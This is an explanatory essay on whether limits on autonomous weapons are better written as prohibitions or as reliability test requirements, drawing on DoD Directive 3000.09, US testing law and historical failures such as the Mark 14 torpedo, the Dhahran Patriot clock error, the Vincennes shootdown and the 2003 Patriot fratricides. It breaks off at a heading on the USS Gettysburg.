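# Writing limits on autonomous weapons as reliability and test requirements

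## Two ways to limit an autonomous weapon: forbid it or make it pass a test

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's standing policy on such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A drone that flies to an area, then finds and strikes a vehicle that no person chose, meets this definition. A missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose is only semi-autonomous under the directive.

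Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Analysts disagree on whether any army has fielded a more general version. According to the same article, Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator in control. But CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

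Take one imagined limit on these weapons, written in two ways:

- No weapon may select human targets by itself.
- No weapon may select human targets by itself until it has shown a stated error rate in realistic trials.

A limit on an autonomous weapon can be written as a prohibition, which forbids the weapon however well it performs, or as a test requirement, which allows the weapon once it has shown a specified level of performance under specified conditions.

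The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons (2026) counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations that have called for a ban. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants prohibitions, alongside regulations, in US law and in a new treaty. The US government does not support a ban, and its policy is closer to requiring weapons to pass a test. When the Pentagon revised its directive in January 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and instead sets requirements, Breaking Defense reported.

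### The parts of a limit

Both imagined sentences are incomplete. Before anyone can enforce a limit, its drafters must decide what it covers, what standard it sets, who judges whether a weapon meets it, what happens to a weapon that fails, and who may waive the rule.

A ban and a test requirement would cover the same weapons and raise the same arguments about which weapons are covered. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon stays semi-autonomous if a person picked the "specific target group" it attacks. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones would have to search for them one by one. An official who wants the weapon can say that a human selected those tanks, and then neither the ban nor the test applies.

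The prohibition applies to a weapon however accurate it is, but the test requirement has to set a maximum error rate and specify how errors are counted. If the limit is one error per 100 people the camera classifies, a drone that classifies 10,000 people a day could misjudge 100 of them and still pass. If the limit is one error per 100 attacks, a drone that makes 20 attacks a day could hit a wrong target about once every five days. Drafters also have to say which mistakes matter, because a weapon that never fires would pass a test that counted only wrong targets hit. The Department of Defense addresses this in its directive's glossary, which defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack) to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure for "acceptable".

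Both limits also need someone to judge whether a weapon complies. Under the prohibition, the judge decides whether a weapon selects targets by itself, which can be hard to tell from outside. Just Security notes that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but its operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack. Under the test requirement, the judge has a larger job, because whoever designs the trials largely decides how hard they are. The designer could be the manufacturer, the military service that wants the weapon, or an outsider such as the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test authority.

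A prohibited weapon stays out of use, but if a weapon fails a test, its makers can fix it and try again, or commanders can use it only in the conditions where it passed. Some rules require a test but not a pass. The US statute on operational testing, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces, bars full production of a major weapon until testing is complete and Congress has the Director's report, but the report need not be favourable. The statute therefore imposes a duty to test, not a test requirement as defined above.

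Drafters can include or omit a waiver in either kind of limit. For example, they can add "except with the president's written approval" to a ban and allow no exceptions to a test requirement. Waivers are easy to overlook because people tend to think of bans as absolute and tests as negotiable.

### What testers check

Suppose an army wants a drone that can tell tanks from buses, and specifies that it must identify 95 out of 100 correctly from two kilometres in daylight. Verification checks that the drone meets that specification. Validation checks that the specification fits the real task, which it would not if the enemy moved its tanks at night.

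Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check specifications. For example, engineers fly the drone into fog on a test range to learn when its camera stops being useful. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers fly the drone while tired and in the rain, against a mock enemy that jams its radio. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat use by typical military users.

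Certification is a decision that an authorised body makes based on such evidence. For example, a safety board might sign a finding that the drone's warhead cannot arm inside the launch tube, and no ship may carry the drone without that signature.

Testing can establish that a weapon is reliable, meaning that it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. Safety is a separate property, meaning that the weapon does no unacceptable harm. Lawfulness is a third, and depends on whether the weapon and its use meet the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain.

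The Harpy drone shows that a weapon's reliability doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful. If an enemy parks an air-defence radar beside a block of flats, a Harpy that picks up the signal, dives and destroys the radar has worked as its makers intended, but it may also have killed 40 residents. Whether the attack was lawful depends on what the commander could have known about the flats and on how much the radar mattered, and the drone's radar sensor measures neither. If the engine instead fails on the way and the drone drops into the sea, it has been unreliable, but it has harmed nobody and the launch may have been lawful.

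Drafters can narrow the gap by counting some harms as failures. The Department of Defense partly does this by defining unintended engagements to include civilian damage beyond what the law of war allows. It still reviews legality separately from testing.

### From requirement to fielding

A US weapon begins as a requirement, a written statement of something the armed forces need to be able to do. Until recently, a joint council managed this stage through a process called JCIDS, which a Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* describes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the deputy secretary moved to end JCIDS in August 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). The replacement gives the individual services more authority, according to Bertuca's *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*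 (2026). In a major programme, formal development then starts at a decision point called Milestone B, and developmental testing accompanies the design work. The programme usually enters procurement after Milestone C. The factory builds a small first batch, called low-rate initial production, and military users put the weapon through operational testing. The Director's report follows, and then the decision on full production.

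The independent test therefore comes late, after production has begun. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that Pentagon policy for the two purchasing routes that take most of the weapons budget largely omits practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. Test requirements also vary between programmes. Under the PolicyRisk text, if a programme goes into operational use before the full-production decision, the Director reports as soon as practicable. The production rule does not cover smaller programmes, and in December 2025 Congress created a route that lets some software and hardware programmes skip the initial operational test.

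### Who can undo a limit

To judge how firmly a limit binds, it is more useful to know who can undo it than how it is worded.

A company policy is the weakest form, because the company's own leaders can drop it. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed the pledge in 2025. A contract term is somewhat stronger, since neither side can properly change it alone, but a customer can press for new terms or switch to another supplier. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

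A Pentagon directive binds the whole department, but its leaders can replace it without a vote in Congress. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has required the secretary to notify its defence committees of any change within 30 days. Members can object to a change but can't veto it. Undoing a statute requires both houses of Congress to pass a new one and the president to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto.

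A treaty ranks first because changing its text requires the agreement of other states, which makes it the hardest form to rewrite. But leaving a treaty can be much easier. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. A treaty may be less of an obstacle than a statute for a president who wants to remove a limit, unless Congress has also written the treaty's terms into domestic law.

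Prohibitions and test requirements can both exist at every one of these ranks. Some of the examples below are real and some imagined.

| Legal form | A prohibition | A test requirement or duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Google's former weapons pledge | A rule to release a model only after it passes set trials (imagined) |
| Contract term | Anthropic's safeguard against use in fully autonomous weapons | A trial the product must pass before the customer pays (imagined) |
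| Pentagon directive | A ban on arming one class of drone (imagined) | The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 |
| Statute | A ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons (2026 Senate draft) | Operational testing before full production of major weapons |
| Treaty | The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons | The 1996 cap on how many scattered landmines may fail to self-destruct |

Only a comparison within a row, where the same kind of institution sets both limits, isolates the effect of the wording. The best-known US examples fall in different rows, with the test rules in statute and the moral refusals in company policy. If a statutory test rule outlasts a company's ethical pledge, the most likely explanation is that Congress changes its rules less readily than a board of directors does, so the case is very weak evidence that tests outlast bans.

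In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into statute and add criteria for testing, Liang reports. The same draft would categorically forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill faced an uncertain path through the full Congress, but if enacted it may allow a fairer comparison between a prohibition and test requirements, because both would have the same legal rank.

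### Five pressures on a limit

Durability is how well a limit survives new leaders, urgent need, technical progress, the weakening of its enforcer, and redefinition of what it covers.

New leaders may not share the aims of the people who wrote the rule. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang reads as a sign that the Department of Defense would reassess earlier restraints. Officials can also agree with a rule but want to set it aside when a need is urgent. The department's deputy secretary may waive the directive's senior review, the extra approval by top officials that some autonomous weapons require, in cases of "urgent military need".

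A rule's enforcer can become weaker even if the rule's text doesn't change. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the DOT&E office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, even as the Senate draft would give that office new duties on autonomous weapons. Redefining a term can also change what a rule covers without changing its text. CSIS wants "autonomous weapon system" to include the software that assigns targets to drones, which would widen the directive's scope, whereas a narrower definition would exclude some weapons.

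The effect of technical progress is harder to judge. According to CSIS, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so that policy keeps pace with AI. Suppose the imagined test requirement allows at most one error in 100, and a drone in 2030 makes one in 500. The drone passes and is used in war. The requirement still applies to the next drone, but it no longer keeps this one from choosing people to attack. People who wanted to keep bad machines off the battlefield will consider that a success, while those who wanted no machine to make the choice will say the limit is gone.

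It seems fairest to say that a prohibition lasts as long as the weapon stays forbidden, and a test requirement lasts as long as weapons must pass before anyone may use them. Neither kind of rule has lasted if officials waive it whenever it would block a weapon, even if nobody ever repeals it.

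## The argument that test requirements outlast prohibitions

A limit that rests on a moral view can lose its support when people who reject that view take office. If the limit also serves something those people want, they have their own reason to keep it. The case for test requirements builds on this, in five steps:

1. Commanders themselves want weapons that do not hit friends, miss enemies or behave unpredictably.
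2. Militaries already have test bodies, budgets and legal gates that can carry such a limit.
3. Inspectors can check whether a weapon passed a test, whereas people dispute whether it complies with a moral principle.
4. A technical requirement attracts less political attack than an ethical one.
5. So the limit survives leaders who reject the ethics.

Different people have argued for different steps of the argument, and several of them would not accept the last step. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, comes closest to making the whole argument. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposed that states demand strict certification of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. But Cummings argued that certification is the better policy,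 not that it lasts longer.

### Commanders want weapons that work

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". He reasons that an unsafe weapon by definition works badly, and that its operators may die as a result. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the original directive, also sees strong institutional reasons for armed forces to want robust equipment. He writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that militaries often accept a bulkier or clumsier product to get one that survives harsh conditions.

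Scharre does not conclude that this interest protects testing. Armed forces accept some accidents as part of preparing for war. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to combat. Fear that a rival will field AI first could tempt armed forces to cut tests short. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Scharre repeated a question from Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, about what the United States would do if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. A commander losing to a faster enemy might rationally choose a faster but less reliable weapon.

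Commanders' aims also differ from the purpose of the limit. An army suffers the losses from friendly fire, but it doesn't suffer all the harm when it hits civilians. Suppose engineers can tune a drone's recognition software in two ways. On the cautious setting, it misses 20 of every 100 enemy trucks and hits one civilian truck. On the aggressive setting, it misses five and hits six civilian trucks. Neither setting endangers friendly troops. A commander who mostly cares about enemy trucks will choose the aggressive setting. The manufacturer has even less at stake, because US weapon makers have legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Cummings wants to end that protection.

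The best reply is that many of these errors share a cause. Software that confuses a civilian truck with an enemy one may well confuse a friendly one too, and a missile that hits the wrong truck can't be used on the right one. This reply covers mistaken identity, but it does little for people who live beside a correctly identified target. Drafters can count these people's deaths as failures, as Directive 3000.09 partly does, but they would then be relying again on a moral judgement, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

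Even when soldiers want a safe weapon, they can't rewrite the rule. Horowitz told Schneider that the incentives on troops in the field don't necessarily apply to senior leaders. Horowitz was talking about AI tools for planning operations, but senior leaders also sign the waivers.

Researchers could help settle this by sorting the faults in test records by whom they would have harmed. The premise holds in its broad form if programmes fix faults that endanger civilians about as fast as those that endanger their own troops. If they promptly fix only the faults that endanger their troops, self-interest supports a much narrower limit.

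### The machinery already exists

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2025 that nobody in the world is better at testing than the US military services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the directive as a collection of requirements that every weapon already has to meet, plus an extra review for some autonomous weapons. Test officials have begun to adapt their methods to AI. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists things to examine during development, including unexpected behaviour, operators' trust in the machine and compliance with responsible-AI policies.

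However, reviews in the purchasing process can enforce a prohibition too. Every US weapon goes through a legal review, and Horowitz points out that an autonomous weapon nobody could use lawfully would fail it. If Congress banned weapons that select human targets, the same lawyers could enforce the ban at the same stage. The existing reviews are a reason to attach a limit to the purchasing process, whether drafters word it as a test requirement or a prohibition.

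Officials can also waive a test requirement. Even people who want firmer limits allow for this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, but would let operational commanders waive it. Waivers are better than quiet neglect, at least if they expire and Congress hears about them, because somebody has to make and sign the decision and the rule still applies to the next weapon.

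A harder problem is that the services built their test system for products that change slowly. Shanahan said they were used to software upgrades every couple of years, whereas AI updates may arrive within hours or days, and the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test them. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, called for continuous testing, including during training and operations. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) adds that developers make critical safety decisions while acquiring and writing the software, so bringing in military operators only for the final tests may be too late.

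Suppose a drone passes its trials on Monday and receives new software on Tuesday. If the rule requires a full retest, commanders at war will probably ask for waivers every week. If it exempts updates, the drone in use may soon have little in common with the one that passed.

The relevant evidence is how leaders responded when a weapon they wanted was about to fail its tests. A few cases in which they delayed or redesigned the weapon would support the premise more than hundreds of routine passes would. A pattern of waivers in such cases would refute it.

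### A pass is easier to check than a principle

Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that testing replaces the question of whether AI can be trustworthy with one that people can answer: whether a specific system, in a specific context, does its task in a way that meets legal obligations. Callahan works for Scale AI, which supplies AI to the military, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Cummings similarly complains that "meaningful human control", the standard that many supporters of a ban favour, is ambiguous, because it could mean that a person launches the weapon or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off.

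In *Trust but Verify* (2018), the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks identify a kind of trust that depends only on judgements about how predictable or reliable something is, so it suits any artefact. A test can support that kind of trust. But Roff and Danks think a truly autonomous weapon requires more, because its behaviour in a changing battle won't be predictable enough.

The main objection is that somebody has to choose the passing score. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk, and society decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people. That is roughly the risk people already accept in everyday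 life, and it could not have been derived from reactor physics. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies and their allies will now set the military thresholds, and set them too low.

The choice of benchmark is just as contentious. Cummings would require an autonomous weapon to do better than humans in similar circumstances. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure for defence systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The Institute for Defense Analyses warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. For example, a fleet of drones could make half as many mistakes as soldiers over a year but make most of them on one afternoon, when a local festival fills the roads with vehicles that all the drones misidentify.

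A defender of tests can accept that the threshold is a moral choice and still think a test is an improvement on a prohibition. The drafters argue about the threshold once, and afterwards inspectors only have to compare a result with a number. If a later official raises the permitted error rate from 1% to 5%, anyone can see the change. This argument seems right for a published figure, but much less so for a secret one or for a phrase such as "acceptable levels".

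It is less clear that tests can establish how often a weapon will fail. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of complex new military technologies. He agrees that armed forces should care about accidents, but puts more faith in designing systems to fail gracefully than in predicting how often they will fail. Cummings conceded in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test vision-based weapons for possible errors. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) still treated how much testing is needed as a central question.

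Some prohibitions are very easy to check. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute the success of the ban on poison gas partly to its simplicity. An inspector who finds a gas shell doesn't need statistics to identify a violation. Scharre and Lamberth add that "no AI" would lack this clarity, since people disagree about what counts as AI, so tests may have an advantage for autonomous weapons in particular. But they also find that rules for new technologies do better when they address a weapon's intent than when they fix technical details. A rule about how well a drone's camera recognises tanks, for example, will be of little use once drones find tanks by sound.

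An experiment could test this premise fairly directly. Two independent test teams would judge the same weapon against the same requirement, while two panels of lawyers judged it against a ban. If the premise is right, the test teams should agree with each other more often than the panels do.

### Technical wording attracts less attack

People have acted on this idea more than they have argued for it. When the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, Shanahan described them in terms of performance, promising in *If It's Not Ethical, They Won’t Field It* (2020) that no algorithm would enter service until it met "our level of performance and our standard". ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Works on Guidance for AI Ethical Principles Implementation* reports that Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at Shanahan's centre, said the team had tried to build ethics into every part of its test process.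 An official who dislikes talk of ethics may still find it awkward to oppose a requirement that weapons work.

Opponents can still attack test requirements for causing delay. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) reports that some Pentagon leaders read the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barricade, although it banned nothing. Horowitz thinks fear of process is still slowing the adoption of useful weapons. Josh Wallin, who wrote a CNAS report on improving AI testing, also worries about the Pentagon "getting bogged down in process". None of these people is hostile to testing, so the complaint about delay has a wider audience than a complaint about ethics would.

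President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security offers some early evidence. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it replaced a Biden-era memorandum and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It still calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and it orders officials to draw up standard test methods, which fits the argument. But it also keeps language on human accountability and civil liberties, while dropping the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. This suggests that a rule's survival depends less on whether its language is ethical or technical than on whether it can hold a system back.

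Supporters of testing can reply that delays can be shortened. A leader who complains that trials take 18 months can pay for more test ranges and better simulators without lowering the standard, but applying an ethical rule faster would not satisfy its critics. Still, skipping a test is cheaper than speeding it up, and the proposed cut to DOT&E's budget suggests that leaders notice this. Researchers could check the premise better by tracking budgets and staff as well as texts. Technical wording has protected the limit if new leaders scrap ethics offices but keep paying for independent tests, but not if they defund both.

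### Whether the limit survives

Even if all four premises are true, test requirements may not outlast prohibitions, because a rule few people notice has few people to defend it. Prohibitions attract defenders because they are easy to understand, but the public is unlikely to rally around an error rate in an annex. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the drafters of the landmine and cluster-munition treaties understood how a complete ban stigmatises a weapon, and so put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. Even a mistaken belief in a ban can mobilise people. Kahn writes that Human Rights Watch mistook the 2012 directive for a moratorium, and that this mistake helped start the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

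A test requirement has a smaller and steadier group of defenders than a prohibition does. Testers, auditors and congressional staff can stay in their jobs when an administration changes, and they can defend the requirement without press attention. But many of them work for the leaders the rule is supposed to restrain.

Historical evidence also seems to support prohibitions. After reviewing attempts at arms control since ancient times, Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans have mostly done better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. Countries at war tended to stretch the permitted uses until little of the rule remained. This is the strongest evidence against the argument, but it concerns a somewhat different kind of rule. The failed limits governed which targets enemies could attack during a war, and each side's restraint depended on the other's. A test requirement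 applies mainly before a weapon enters service, and a country can gain from it even if its rivals test nothing. Scharre and Lamberth also think that complicated rules may be more workable in peacetime. Countries might therefore keep to a test requirement until a war makes them urgently need an untested weapon.

Even a test requirement that survives stops blocking a weapon once the weapon passes the test. Marcus's *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions* reprints comments from 2026 in which Shanahan called it ludicrous to consider any large language model "in its current form" for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. A defence secretary who sees nothing wrong with machines choosing whom to kill could agree with him and wait for a better model.

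The fairest comparison would be a case in which a ban and a test requirement of the same legal rank both stood in the way of a weapon that a new leader badly wanted. The argument would gain support if the leader repealed or waived the ban but paid for the trials and accepted a failing result.

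## Weapon failures and what earlier testing missed

If armed forces want reliable weapons for their own reasons, the way they treat weapons that fail should reflect that. Every failure described here followed some form of testing. In most cases, someone knew about the fault beforehand, so it matters who knew and what they could do about it.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* explains that its designers wanted it to explode several feet below a ship's keel, because warships had gained thicker armour and better watertight compartments since the previous war. A magnetic exploder would sense the hull overhead, and a contact exploder would work if the torpedo struck the side.

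Both of the Mark 14's exploders were faulty, and the torpedo also ran about ten feet deeper than its crew had set it. The navy had developed it and two related torpedoes for only $200,000. According to the Naval Undersea Museum, engineers saved money by testing the designs mostly with exercise torpedoes, and tests of live ones against real targets were "almost nonexistent". The depth trials were also misleading because testers used inaccurate depth gauges and practice warheads that did not float like real ones, the popular military site We Are The Mighty reports.

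Submarine captains were the first to notice the depth problem. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, ran his own depth tests. The Bureau of Ordnance, the navy office responsible for torpedoes, objected that his practice torpedoes were badly balanced. Lockwood corrected the balance, repeated the tests and got the same result. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, the Bureau gave way after Admiral King, the commander of the US fleet, wrote to demand a correction.

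NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates the official admission to August 1942. The navy did not order crews to disable the magnetic exploder until June 1943, and it fixed the contact exploder that September, 21 months after the United States entered the war. Long before then, many captains left port with the magnetic exploder switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. In 1942, US submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes and sank 109 ships by the post-war count, according to Defense Media Network. That is about 13 torpedoes per ship, though many would have missed even without the faults.

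A few live shots at an old hull would probably have exposed the bad exploders before the war. Once the fighting began, some faults made others harder to detect. A torpedo that passes ten feet too deep never touches the ship, so nobody learns whether its contact exploder works. Captains who quietly disabled the magnetic exploder also deprived the Bureau of evidence against it. The crews needed a torpedo that worked, but the Bureau controlled the official tests, and agreeing with the crews meant admitting that it had sent them to war with a bad weapon.

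### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby battery of Patriot air-defence missiles was ready but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error.

After a Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be when the radar next scans, and the radar searches only that area, called the "range gate". The prediction requires the time in seconds. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer could hold only 24 bits of it, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tenth of a second.

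A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3.6 million times 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how the error grew, and how far it moved the range gate away from the Scud:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
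| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply that the Scud was moving at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives its speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the Patriot to track a Scud, which it could no longer do once the gate had shifted by 50%. That took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

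The Patriot's slow clock need not have mattered, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar looks, and the same error in both times would cancel out. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that an upgrade had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which exposed the old fault.

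The Patriot would have passed a short test, because its gate is off by only 7 metres after an hour and it can tolerate almost 20 times that. Restarting the computer sets its clock back to zero, so the system would also have passed a thousand one-hour trials if each began with a restart. The army had designed the Patriot to run for only a few hours at one site, against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. Against such an aircraft, the clock error would have taken about 60 hours to shift a gate of the same size by half, so tests that copied the expected conditions would have missed the fault.

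The army was warned on 11 February, when Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but GAO found that army officials had not made this calculation. They assumed that other crews did not run their Patriots for so long. Even so, they released corrected software within five days. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud strike there.

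Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have cleared the error. If the army had told crews the longest run anyone had tested, they could have stayed within it with little interruption. This is a good reason for test requirements to state their conditions, and for making sure that the weapon's users know them. After the failure, the army ran an endurance test.

### Correct data on the *Vincennes*

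The cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps classify them and can control the ship's missiles. On 3 July 1988, during an encounter with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the cruiser's crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said the plane had been diving and was outside its usual air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Aegis had supplied the right altitude, but the crew reported that the plane was descending.

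The official investigations mainly blamed human error under stress. Ding's *Machine Failing* looks further back, to the design of the display. It had no indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different moments. They had about four minutes between the plane's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. RCA's managers had some good reasons to resist, including limited screen space, and Jaffe's supervisor said the navy had never asked for one. If the navy never did, Aegis could have passed verification against its specification and still failed validation, because the specification did not meet a frightened crew's needs.

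Ding also considers a stranger possibility, that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number while the crew were watching it, and the old number then passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending.

GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), published three weeks after the shootdown but based on earlier fieldwork, found that trials of Aegis cruisers at sea had given crews a good deal of warning. Before tests of radar jamming, aircraft dropped chaff, which clutters radar screens, and then flew clear of the area. Notices also gave the crew a window of six to eight hours in which a test would happen. GAO concluded that the lack of stress had biased the results in Aegis's favour. A crew that knows an attack is coming can practise shooting it down, but not deciding whether there is an attack at all, as the crew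 of the *Vincennes* had to.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe said the navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced discipline, and the memorandum approving the inquiry, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), withdrew an administrative censure.

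This case is weak evidence for trusting the machine over the crew, though supporters of autonomous weapons could cite it. Altitude is only one clue to what an aircraft is, and nobody knows what Aegis would have done without a crew to make the decision.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. About a week later, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between these incidents, a Patriot's radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery.

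The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But the software classified one of the two friendly aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

Several problems had combined. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very badly, and Patriot batteries received little information from other air-defence systems. The batteries also ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

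The error rate depends heavily on what testers count. Two shootdowns in 41,000 friendly flights is a rate of about 0.005%, and a trial with 1,000 flights would probably have had none. But the Patriots fired on only 11 targets (nine missiles and two friendly aircraft), so 18% of their targets were friendly.

US Central Command blamed a faulty identification transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, he called for much tighter rules of engagement if a Patriot could not tell a plane from a missile. A prohibition that depends on the type of target can be only as reliable as whatever identifies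 the target, so a ban on attacking aircraft would not have been enough, because the software had classified both planes as missiles.

The Defense Science Board said the identification fault had appeared in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. According to *Machine Failing*, operational testers had also found that Patriots might mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but the army neither corrected this nor covered it in training. John Hawley, an army psychologist who tested an early Patriot control panel, recalled that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Hawley said the army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

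Another fault, harder to foresee, could arise when several Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft. Their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track, which may explain the loss of the F/A-18. Testing a single battery could not have revealed this fault. After the shootdowns, the army upgraded the software and adjusted the displays, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

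### The USS *Gettysburg*

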